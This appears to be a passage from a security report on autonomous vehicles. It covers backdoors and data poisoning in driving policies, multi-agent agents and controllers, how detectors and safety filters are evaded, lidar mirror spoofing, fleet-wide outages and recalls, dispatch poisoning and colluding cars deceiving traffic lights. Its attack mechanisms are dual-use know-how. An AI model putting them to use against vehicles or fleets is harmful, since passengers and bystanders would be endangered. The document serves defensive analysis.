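On the hard task, the poisoned agent failed in 33 runs without any trigger, compared with 18 for the clean agent, and an attentive tester might notice the difference. But a developer who has only the poisoned dataset has no clean agent for comparison. The attack did not work in one setting, the hard task with an agent that simply imitated the recorded driving. That agent failed 31 percent of the time with the trigger and 35 percent without it.

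In early versions of the backdoor, traffic that merely resembled the trigger made the agents fail in 78 to 100 percent of runs, which a test driver would soon notice. Chen and colleagues then added as many decoy records as poisoned ones, in which similar movements led to normal driving, and the failures dropped to between 0 and 13 percent. Poisoning more of the data was less useful to the attacker, because at 40 percent the agent's normal reward on the hard task fell from 268 to 67.

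### What several learning agents add

If a whole fleet runs one shared policy, a backdoor in that policy is in every car. But an attacker may not need to reach every car. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in one member of a cooperating team and left the other members' policies untouched. They tested the attack in StarCraft II battles and a pursuit game, not on cars.

The trigger is a short sequence of movements by an opposing unit. For a set period afterwards, the backdoored agent follows what it learned from a corrupted reward:

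r = (1 − λ) · r_fail + λ · r_dev

The first part, r_fail, rises as the teammates' observations get closer to those recorded in the team's worst moments. The second, r_dev, counts the teammates whose next action changes because of what the backdoored agent did. The attack cut the team's win rate by 84 percent with only the first part, by 16 percent with only the second, and by 97 percent with both weighted equally. Leading teammates into bad positions therefore did more damage than changing their next actions.

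The poisoned episodes made up only 2 to 5 percent of training. One team of eight agents was trained with multi-agent PPO, the method behind the Interstate 24 speed-limit signs. It won 97.5 percent of battles without the backdoor, 91.6 percent with the backdoor dormant and 18.4 percent after the trigger. When trained with two other methods, the same team won 3 to 5 percent after the trigger. In the recorded battles, the backdoored agent wandered off within sight of its teammates, some followed it, and the opponents killed the rest.

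Fang and colleagues did not test how much of the damage comes simply from losing a useful team member. They suggest that connected cars could be a target. In a platoon or a cooperative merge, an attack would also endanger people in cars whose policies had not been tampered with, and drivers outside the group.

Attackers can also tamper with training when cars learn from one another. In federated learning, each car trains on its own data and uploads changes to the model instead of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) used poisoned uploads to make a model predict a turn whenever a coloured mark appeared in the camera image, and the attack got past at least one defence. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) reached 90 percent success by poisoning under 10 percent of one participant's data,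 though that figure is for a participant learning alone.

*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes an attack that splits a backdoor among several policies. An honest agent that learns from all of them acquires the complete backdoor. A developer who inspected each policy separately could therefore approve every one and still end up with a backdoored agent.

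### Conventional controllers can carry backdoors too

Neural networks are not necessary for any of this. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, a paper from the USENIX Security conference in 2026, planted backdoors in the simple controllers that keep a car at its set distance or in its lane. The best known of these is the PID controller. Leaving out the time step, it computes:

u = K_p · e + K_i · Σe + K_d · Δe

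Here u is the command, such as an acceleration, e is the difference between the actual and the desired distance, Σe is the sum of past differences and Δe is the latest change in e. The controller has three adjustable numbers, K_p, K_i and K_d. Engineers often calculate them from recorded driving, so corrupted recordings produce bad values.

Burbano and colleagues looked for small changes to part of the data that would make the controller overreact as strongly as possible to one trigger, a car ahead speeding up and slowing down at a particular rhythm, but remain stable otherwise. In the same way, a playground swing barely responds to random pushes but climbs higher when the pushes match its own rhythm.

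In the CARLA simulator, an uninvolved car drove between the attacker and the victim. It copied the attacker's changes of speed, and the victim behind ran into it. The attacker drove on undamaged. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a crash for the PID controller and for a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which uses more measurements.

| Controller | Attacker accelerates or brakes at up to 3 m/s² | Attacker accelerates or brakes at 3.5 to 5 m/s² | Same manoeuvres, no backdoor |
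|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| LQR | 78% | 100% | 0% |

The 100 percent crash rate in the paper's abstract thus applies only to the harsher manoeuvres. In a lane-keeping test, where marks on the road triggered the backdoor, the victim crossed the lane line by 62 percent of its width with PID and 43 percent with LQR, and not at all with a clean controller. Tests with two small laboratory robots gave similar results. The follower crashed in half the runs at the gentlest setting and in every run at the two stronger settings, but never without the backdoor.

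Like driving policies, these controllers come from data that an attacker could reach, but they are much easier to check. An engineer can calculate how strongly a simple controller amplifies each rhythm, and the poisoned LQR cruise controller amplified its worst one about fivefold. There is no comparably simple calculation for a network with millions of parameters. The same car can have both a poisoned policy and a poisoned controller, because policies such as Yu and Liu's choose a manoeuvre and a conventional controller carries it out.

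### Hiding a backdoor in one of many networks

Some systems use a *SuperNet*, a large network that contains a huge number of smaller ones that share weights. A car could use a slow, accurate subnetwork in a storm and a faster one on a clear day. Training a SuperNet can take more than a thousand hours of graphics-processor time, so organisations often share trained ones, which could spread a poisoned copy.

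*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) confines a backdoor to a chosen subnetwork. Ordinary poisoning spreads a backdoor through the shared weights, so a tester could find it in any subnetwork. The method trains the target to respond to the trigger and the other subnetworks to classify the same images correctly, with more pressure on the subnetworks that differ most from the target.

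They tested the attack on image classifiers, including one for traffic signs, and used driving only as a motivating example. Georgia Tech, where most of the team works, announced a 99 percent success rate. The best results reach that level, but on traffic signs the attack on one SuperNet succeeded 75 percent of the time when it targeted the smallest subnetwork and 81 percent when it targeted the largest. A misread sign could endanger passengers and anyone at the junction, but they did not test how a car would react to one.

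The team calculated that a defender would have to test 66 subnetworks on average to find an affected one, and 250 in the stealthiest case. For a 95 percent chance of finding one in that case, a defender would have to test about 750. The calculation also relies on measuring how each subnetwork responds to the attacker's trigger, which a real defender would not know. However, a manufacturer could avoid sampling at random from the roughly 10¹⁹ possible subnetworks by limiting the car to a short list and testing each one.

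### How the defences fared

Several of these studies also tried to detect or remove their own backdoors.

| Defence | Tried against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the network's internal responses into normal and suspicious | Fang and colleagues | Two methods, neither of which separated poisoned from clean samples |
| BIRD, which reconstructs a likely trigger and looks for a sharp fall in reward | Fang and colleagues | Detected the backdoor in 2 of 9 teams |
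| Automated search for dangerous manoeuvres | Burbano and colleagues | 1 crash in 60 runs |
| Smoothing the recorded paths before training | Chen and colleagues | Failures fell from 100% to 21–31% for sudden braking; no change for the left turn |
| Limiting each record's influence on training and adding noise | Chen and colleagues | No reduction in failures |
| Penalising large controller values | Burbano and colleagues | Lower peak amplification in 3 of 4 controllers |

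Most of these tools look for a trigger and a bad action that occur together. In BLAST the bad behaviour starts after the trigger has finished, so BIRD detected no sudden fall in reward while its reconstructed trigger was present. The manoeuvre search failed for a related reason, because it always selected the step that brought the cars closest to a collision, but the attack requires the danger to fall for a while before it rises. These teams tested their own attacks against tools that others had built for different attacks, so the results are better evidence about the available tools than about what a dedicated defence could do.

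Burbano and colleagues built a defense for LQR controllers that limits the amplification for every possible corruption of the data up to a stated size, and they report no crashes in simulations that used it. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker changes the data by more than the engineer assumed, and it has no equivalent for neural policies.

They also advise developers to audit where their data comes from. Provenance records show who collected the data and whether anyone has altered it since. As with signed messages between cars, these records don't help if the attacker corrupted the logger.

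Retraining on trusted data may weaken a backdoor, but Wang, Sarkar and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers in which fine-tuning and removing dormant neurons reduced normal performance. Self-play training at Gigaflow's prices is cheap enough that a developer who doubted a policy could discard it and train another from scratch. That would remove a backdoor planted in the weights, but not one that came from the simulator or the reward code.

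Behavioural monitoring checks the car's actions, so it can work without knowledge of the trigger. A sudden left turn into traffic is dangerous whatever caused it, and a separate check could in principle block it. The congestion backdoor in *Stop-and-Go* would be harder to detect, because each slowdown looks like ordinary driving.

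## Safety filters and emergency stops

A *safety filter* is a separate check between a car's learned policy and its steering and brakes. The filter predicts where each proposed action would take the car, and whether the car would hit something or break a rule. If it predicts no collision or violation, the car carries out the action. Otherwise the car takes a safer action or, if there is none, brakes to a stop.

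A safety filter works the same way whether the policy's mistake comes from poor training, a backdoor or a malicious driver nearby. However, if a car stops whenever a situation is unclear, attackers can try to make it stop.

### How a filter overrules the policy

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, distinguish three methods for preventing unsafe actions. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, replacement swaps an unsafe action for one already checked, and projection changes the action only as much as safety requires.

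Masking is how the speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 keep to their 10 mph rule. The policy gives a probability to each limit, and the mask removes every limit a in the set:

I = { a : a > a_down + 10 }

a_down is the downstream neighbour's intended speed limit. If that limit is 40 mph, the mask removes 60 and 70, and the policy picks from 30, 40 and 50. Later rules cap each sign's limit at the legal maximum, keep it close to the actual traffic speed and remove isolated jumps.

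Up to 98 percent of decisions took effect unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues count choices made after masking, so the figure doesn't measure how often the mask removed the speed limit that the policy preferred. It also excludes ten signs with lower legal maximums. With those included, the share was 81 percent westbound and 87 percent eastbound.

The planner in PlusAI's trucks generates several whole paths, and a layer called Guardrails screens them with collision checks and other basic constraints before the truck commits to one. PlusAI does not say in this account what the truck does if every path fails or, more importantly for security, whether Guardrails uses the same sensor data as the planner.

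### The barrier inequality

Projection often relies on a *control barrier function*. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, define it as a function h of the car's state that is zero or positive whenever the car is in the safe set. The filter keeps h from becoming negative by limiting how fast it can fall:

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the state at step k, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the safety margin that the car may use up in one step. With λ = 0.2, a margin of 10 m may shrink to no less than 8 m in one step. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that satisfy the inequality.

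If h is poorly chosen, the inequality can require braking too late to prevent a crash. Suppose h is the distance to a stopped lorry, and a car approaches at 12 m/s (43 km/h) with ten steps a second. The car covers 1.2 m per step, so with λ = 0.2 the inequality requires no braking until the lorry is 6 m away. At 6 m/s², the hardest braking available to Xu and colleagues' simulated cars, the car needs 12 m to stop. Even if it brakes that hard from 6 m away, it hits the lorry at about 31 km/h, and in the last few metres no possible action satisfies the inequality.

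### The gap a car has to keep

A better h subtracts the distance that the car needs to stop:

h = d − v·τ − v²/(2b)

Here d is the measured distance to the obstacle, v the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act and b the deceleration. At 12 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 6 m before the brakes act and another 12 m while braking, so the filter has to keep a gap of 18 m. At 24 m/s (86 km/h) the gap grows to 12 + 48 = 60 m, because the braking distance rises with the square of the speed.

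Suppose an attacker makes every distance reading 4 m too long. The filter, working as designed, triggers the brakes when it calculates that the lorry is 18 m away, but the lorry is really 14 m away. The car travels 6 m before the brakes act, so it has 8 m left to stop but needs 12 m, and it hits the lorry at 25 km/h.

In this example, the impact speed is √(2be), where e is the error in the distance. It does not depend on the car's speed before braking, as long as e is shorter than the braking distance. An error of 1 m gives an impact speed of 12 km/h, and an error of 10 m, which the largest changes tested by Wei and colleagues could represent, gives 39 km/h. Adding a few metres to the required gap would absorb small errors, but the car would also brake earlier for everything.

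### A filter for cooperating cars

Xu and colleagues extend the idea to many cars. At each step, their filter predicts what would happen if a car took the proposed action once and then braked as hard as possible along its route until it stopped. The filter uses the smallest gap along that path in place of h. A car that starts with enough room to stop always has at least one permitted action, which is to brake.

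Each car filters its own actions using every car's state and route, which are broadcast once per step. Each pair of cars divides the spare room between them, and the car approaching the other takes more of the responsibility.

The team tested the filter in simulation on maps of a real roundabout and a real junction in Aachen, Germany. Without it, even the safest policies collided 0.05 times per km on the map they had trained on and 0.59 times per km on the other. With it, less-trained, more dangerous policies had no collisions on either map. On the roundabout, their median journey took 14 percent less time than the median for the 1,264 human drivers in recorded traffic, so the protection did not come from driving slowly.

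The filter's mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on where the proposed actions come from, so it applies to a sabotaged policy as well as an undertrained one. But it requires the cars to cooperate and their broadcasts to be accurate and free of delay, and a compromised car can break both conditions. The minimum clearance between cars in these tests was 10 cm, so a car that reported its position half a metre off could cause a collision that the filter had ruled out. The constraints cover only lane edges and other cars in the system, so the guarantee doesn't protect pedestrians or cyclists.

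### What gets past a filter

The table applies these limits to the attacks described in earlier sections. Its assessments are based on how the mechanisms work, since none of the studies above tested a filter against all of these attacks.

| Attack | Does a filter block it? | Who is at risk if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoored policy turns into oncoming traffic | Yes, if the filter's own data are accurate | Passengers and bystanders |
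| False readings reach the policy but not the filter | Yes, when the resulting action is unsafe | Passengers and bystanders |
| False readings or messages reach both | No | Passengers and bystanders |
| A backdoored policy brakes suddenly | Usually not, because braking is the fallback | Passengers and drivers behind |
| A backdoored policy recreates stop-and-go waves | No, because each action is safe on its own | Everyone on the road, through delay |
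| A false obstacle, or a person in the way | No, and the filter may itself stop the car | Passengers and drivers behind |

A filter therefore protects best when it has its own sensors, because an attacker then has to deceive two systems at once, and someone who has reached only the policy's input gains little. The filter is also software, so an insider who can change the policy may be able to change the filter too. Zhu and colleagues also argue that an attacker can exploit known safety constraints, which is another reason a filter should not be the only defence.

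### Making a car stop on purpose

*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) looked for ways that ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes left beside the road, could make a car stop needlessly. It found nine previously unknown weaknesses in three planners from open-source driving systems. The sensors detected the boxes correctly, but the planners were too cautious about them.

A mirror can make a car stop for something that isn't there. It reflects the lidar's laser beams onto a real object, often the approaching car, and the sensor registers a copy of that object behind the mirror. The light travels the measured distance, so checks for forged laser pulses don't detect the attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested this on a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, at 8 km/h with a safety driver on board. Every successful attack triggered the car's stopping procedure. With the mirror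 at a shallow angle, the false obstacle appeared only when the car was a few metres away, and the car braked sharply.

In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) reproduced the attack in the CARLA simulator and added a second car. The attacked car stopped in all ten runs at each of two mirror angles. It usually stood still for less than a second, but a following car that reacted after 1.75 seconds hit it in all five runs. There were no stops or crashes when the mirror was present but not reflecting. The attacked car was turning at only about 2 m/s, so the test gives little evidence about injuries at higher speeds.

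An unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a safety filter brakes a car from 12 m/s at 6 m/s² for a false obstacle, and a driver one second behind reacts after 1.75 seconds and brakes equally hard. By the braking formula, the driver behind needs 9 m more road than is available and hits the stopped car at about 37 km/h. Passengers in both cars could be hurt, even though the filter kept the first car from hitting anything ahead.

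Bouferroum and colleagues' defence looks for points that appear to lie behind a flat solid surface and are darker than their surroundings, because the light has bounced off the mirror twice. On nine recordings of the attack on a real car, it removed 96.3 percent of the false obstacle's points and almost no other points. In simulation, the attacked car no longer stopped for the false obstacle. However, points behind a suspected mirror reach the driving software about 0.7 seconds late, and a car at 30 km/h travels 6 m in that time. The defence also assumes that the mirror is flat and fixed.

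### When stopping does harm

Xu and colleagues assume in their proof that every car cooperates, so a car that has stopped clear of the others stays safe. Cooperation isn't guaranteed in real traffic, and stops have hurt people even when no attacker was involved.

Test drivers have been the people most exposed to sudden braking so far, and they sit through the same braking as passengers. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox cars in 2024 and 2025. The count comes from US workplace-safety records that TechCrunch obtained. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after unexplained braking. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars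 were still braking too hard in July 2026.

Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that the cars often braked for debris that did not exist, and that Zoox's software sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly. It notes that the records are incomplete because the reporting rules are narrow, so the true number of injuries may be higher.

Sudden braking also puts drivers behind at risk. The Washington Times (2024) reported that US regulators had opened an investigation into Zoox after motorcycles rear-ended two of its cars that had braked suddenly.

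Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026, all serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, though half of those happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a red light. A couple may have happened after the Waymo braked for something that was not there. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always being too cautious.

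In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for motorways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no hard shoulder. Other drivers went round it for over two minutes, until an SUV doing so collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 4.5 m onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain. In March 2026, a rider in Miami reported that a Waymo car had braked hard at the edge of its service area and blocked a motorway ramp for 45 minutes.

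Stopping can also be the wrong response after a collision. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo car, which braked but ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Moving can be worse, as in San Francisco in 2023, when a woman was trapped under a Cruise robotaxi after a crash and the car dragged her about 6 m while pulling over. Always stopping or always pulling over after a collision would be wrong in one of these cases, so the car needs to detect what is under it.

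Caution still seems to prevent far more harm than it causes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. But that record reflects stops that no attacker caused. An attacker could choose to stop a car somewhere dangerous, such as just past a motorway ramp.

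### Stuck with an attacker outside

In January 2026 a man attacked a Waymo car in San Francisco with three passengers inside. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes how the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. They called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and the software does not let riders take the wheel. After about six minutes the man moved far enough away for the car to leave, and the police arrived shortly afterwards.

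The case shows the drawback of leaving such situations to remote staff and the police. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) raises the question of whether the car should have tried to get away, even at the risk of hitting the man or a pedestrian. It is hard for a car to tell an attacker from someone harmless, which is also the problem with training a car to push past people. Keeping the rule is defensible, but the passengers bear the risk, and one of them no longer rides in Waymo cars at night.

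Anders Sorman-Nilsson, whose Waymo car in Los Angeles was surrounded by five people on e-bikes trying to open its doors, told the New York Times that he felt safer than he would have in a taxi. He said that the cameras were recording and that a frightened driver might have told him to hand over his wallet or phone.

Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all let riders end a trip early, according to Engadget. The car then looks for a safe place to stop, which does not help a rider whose car has already stopped with an attacker at the window.

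## Attacks and failures that hit a whole fleet

A thousand robotaxis can make the same mistake in the same minute, which human drivers rarely do, because the robotaxis share a policy, a map, an update service, a dispatch system and a remote-assistance centre. Engineers call a breakdown of such a shared part a *common-cause failure*.

Average safety figures do not show the risk of a whole fleet failing at once. Suppose each of 100 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping unexpectedly in any given hour. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all 100 stop in the same hour is 0.001¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰⁰. If instead 1 percent of each car's stops come from a shared cause that halts every car, the chance rises to 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about once in 11 years. Each car still stops as often as before, so a record of stops or crashes per mile would look the same for both fleets.

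### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, the service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" that halted more than 100 cars, according to *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The figure of at least 100 came from a traffic officer in a video, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

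During Baidu's robotaxi outage in Wuhan, some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out, and local media reported that a few sat there for nearly two hours. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that help was on its way, and walked off. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

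Baidu had still not published the cause in September, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial technology outlet 金融科技日报. The article repeats a passenger's account that customer service had blamed a network fault. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that this triggered their *minimum-risk strategy*, the rule that makes a car stop when it cannot safely continue. The commentary gives no source for this.

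Nobody has produced evidence of an attack. If a lost connection caused the failure, though, an attacker could stop a fleet by cutting it off from its servers, without tampering with the driving policy. Stopping when the connection drops is sensible for one car but hazardous when a hundred cars do it at once on a ring road.

The stoppage also affected companies that had no part in it. Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. They resumed issuing licences in July, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports, and Baidu's cars were carrying passengers again in parts of Wuhan by August.

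### San Francisco, December 2025

The cause of the San Francisco stoppage is better documented. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of the city and darkened its traffic lights. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, but that figure may count stops instead of cars. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, and one car can stop several times.

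People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers spent nearly three hours on 31 calls to Waymo, on a day when emergency calls rose by 40 percent. Most of the people affected were not riding in a Waymo.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the blackout. But a car sometimes requests confirmation of its choice from remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and a car without a connection cannot reach remote staff.

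A simple model shows how suddenly such a centre can fail. Let N be the number of cars, c the number of staff, s the time that one request takes, and T the time that a car drives between requests. Once the staff are all busy, they clear c/s requests a minute, and each car's average wait is:

W = N·s/c − T − s

In a hypothetical fleet, 20 staff answer requests for help from 1,000 cars, and each request takes one minute. (Waymo has not disclosed its own numbers.) If each car requests help once every two hours, about eight staff are busy at a time and cars hardly wait. If a blackout makes each car request help after every ten minutes of driving, the staff can answer 20 requests a minute, so they reach each car only once every 50 minutes. Each car then waits 39 minutes for help, and about 800 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment. Doubling the staff would reduce that to about 600,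 and halving how often the cars request help would have the same effect and cost less.

Waymo sent its whole fleet an update that gives each car information about power cuts, so that it can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less hesitation. Waymo also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had trained more hotline staff and begun to rank problems by urgency, but it declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car.

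The blackout was an accident, but an attacker could cause a similar failure without a break-in. Anything that makes hundreds of cars unsure within the same hour could overwhelm the centre's staff. Using cones or mirrors would require people in hundreds of places, so an attacker would more likely put false data into a shared source, such as a feed of road closures. An attacker could also wait for a real emergency, when the staff are already busy and blocked streets do the most harm.

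### One fault in 3,791 cars

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists 3,791 affected vehicles, all with the defect.

Waymo responded the same day by changing the fleet's maps and barring the cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. No owner had to bring a car to a garage, because Waymo owns them all. The great advantage of a shared system is that one car's mistake can lead to a restriction on every car within hours.

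The restriction did not repair the software, and Waymo was still developing the full remedy when NHTSA wrote to the company on 11 May (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Waymo later paused its service in Atlanta after a car drove into another flooded street. On 18 November it paused service in San Francisco because cars were blocking flooded junctions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026).

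A June recall covered 3,871 cars that might enter closed motorway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, more than in the flood recall, because they could enter closed motorway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane fault. The hand-signal recall followed a collision in which something briefly hid the officer directing a car.

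A repair can also fail across the whole fleet. US investigators are examining whether an update from late 2025 stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the known violations came after the company said it had installed the fix.

All of these were faults in the cars' own software, not attacks. But the April response shows that whoever controls the update channel can change where thousands of cars drive in a single day. An intruder could keep robotaxis out of a district, or quietly lift the restriction that keeps them away from floods. Replacing the driving policy itself would be worse, since the new one could contain any of the backdoors that researchers have planted in simulation.

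Operators can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing changes in stages. Sending a new policy to 1 percent of 3,791 cars first would expose only about 38 of them. Staging also delays urgent repairs, so a reasonable compromise is to release new restrictions at once and stage any change that loosens a restriction or alters how the cars drive. A restriction can strand riders, so it still needs a signature from more than one person.

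### How dispatch decides where cars go

A dispatch system matches waiting riders to cars and moves idle cars to places where it predicts riders will soon be. In a learned version, each idle car can be an agent. It observes the time of day and the number of riders and cars in its own and neighbouring districts, then stays or moves to a neighbouring district. Its reward is the fare it earns minus the cost of driving there.

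The expected demand usually depends on recent bookings. A simple forecast for a district is:

D_new = (1 − w) · D_old + w · B

Suppose the system forecasts bookings in each district as a weighted average of its previous forecast and the bookings in the last period. The weight on the latest bookings, w, is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the forecast reacts. Districts A and B each have 20 real bookings every ten minutes, and the system divides 40 cars in proportion to the forecasts, so each district gets 20. An attacker then adds 20 false bookings per period in A. With w = 0.5, A's forecast rises from 20 to 30, then 35, and settles at 40. The system then sends about 27 cars to A and 13 to B.

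Riders in B lose a third of their cars, although nobody made a false booking there. Riders in A do no better, because half of the bookings there are false and take up half of its cars. Across both districts, about 27 of the 40 real riders get a car.

False bookings can also have the opposite effect, if the system learns from fares. Many such systems estimate the value V of having a car in district d, and correct the estimate after each trip:

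V(d) ← V(d) + α · [ r + γ · V(d′) − V(d) ]

Here r is the fare, d′ the district where the trip ends and α the learning rate. A false booking earns nothing and leaves the car where it was, so r = 0 and d′ = d. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each false booking lowers V(d) by 1 percent. A hundred in a row would cut a value of 10 to about 3.7, and the system would start to send cars elsewhere. Real fares would push the value up again, so the attacker would have to keep going. This form of poisoning requires access only to the booking app.

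Ordinary ride services have been hit by mass false orders. In 2016 Uber took its Indian rival Ola to court, accusing it of making more than 400,000 false bookings, which Ola denied. In September 2022 attackers sent dozens of Yandex Taxi drivers to the same part of Moscow and caused a traffic jam. Driverless cars were the target of a milder prank in 2025, when the software engineer Riley Walz got about 50 people to order Waymo cars to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at once. Waymo eventually stopped taking bookings around the street for the night.

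These cases show that a crowd of bookings can gather enough cars to block a street, but none shows that an attacker steered a learned forecast. The main harm falls on residents and other drivers, and on riders elsewhere who wait longer. A deposit or no-show fee makes the attack more expensive. A forecast that counts completed trips instead of bookings removes most of the attack's indirect effect, but it reacts more slowly to a real surge in demand, such as after a concert.

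### Cars that deceive traffic lights

Traffic lights can also use learned controllers, and drivers have a motive to deceive them. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) simulated a group of cars that send false information to the lights to shorten their trips.

The simulation used a map of Monaco with 30 signalled junctions. The lights had learned to reduce congestion through a multi-agent method, and each light counted approaching cars from the radio messages the cars sent. Thirty of the 493 cars worked together, and each could pretend to be up to ten vehicles. Signing the messages would not prevent this if a car held several valid certificates.

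The colluding cars had no information about how the lights' policy worked. Their reward in training was the negative of the group's average waiting time. They had to cooperate because two of them arriving at the same junction on different roads need opposite signals. The table gives the average waiting time per trip in seconds.

| What the 30 cars report | Their own wait | Everyone else's wait |
|---|---|---|
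| The truth | 15.33 | 25.31 |
| A random number from 0 to 10 | 3.11 | 34.69 |
| Always ten | 1.95 | 37.59 |
| A number chosen by the learned policy | 1.15 | 40.93 |

The learned attack cut the group's waiting time by 92.5 percent, but always reporting ten cars cut it by 87 percent. The main weakness was therefore that the lights relied on the reported count, and an attacker would need little skill to exploit it. The harm to other drivers varied a lot between runs, so the difference in their waiting time between the last two rows is not reliable.

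The 30 cars saved about 14 seconds each, or 425 seconds in total. The other 463 lost about 16 seconds each, or roughly 7,200 seconds in total, which is about 17 times what the group gained. The drivers of those 463 cars are bystanders to the scheme, and so are passengers in any robotaxi that reports accurately.

Larger groups saved more time in total but less per car, because the members began to compete with one another. Qu and colleagues also estimate that 1,000 training runs could take at least a year on real roads, so frequent updates to the lights' policy would make the attack harder to learn. Updates would not stop cars that always report ten. Stricter certificates would deal with both attacks, as would a camera or road sensor that counts vehicles independently, and a real installation may well have one.

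### Breaking in through ordinary software

An attacker may not need to know anything about machine learning to compromise many cars at once. Carmakers run servers that let owners unlock, start and locate their cars by phone, and a flaw in such a server can expose every car connected to it.

In 2024 the security researcher Sam Curry and colleagues disclosed a flaw in Kia's web systems that let them control the locks and ignition of millions of cars, using little more than a car's number plate. In January 2025 Curry and Shubham Shah described a similar flaw in a Subaru staff portal that covered cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. The carmakers fixed both flaws, which were of a well-known type where a server does not properly check who is making a request or what that person is allowed to do.

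Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported a more dangerous case in October 2025. Its researchers audited an unnamed carmaker and found a previously unknown flaw in a contractor's public application. Through it they reached the *telematics* system, which connects cars to the carmaker's servers. According to Kaspersky, an attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while a car was moving, endangering passengers and people nearby.

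These were ordinary connected cars. A robotaxi company may isolate its driving computers better, but its cars also depend more on its servers for trips, maps and remote help.

For most outsiders, a conventional intrusion looks easier than attacking the learned policy. Someone with the access that the simulated sensor attacks require could often send a harmful command directly. A conventional intrusion also works on every car at once, whereas an adversarial driver has to be near each victim. The tools are better understood, and the attacker can tell before anyone crashes whether the break-in has worked.

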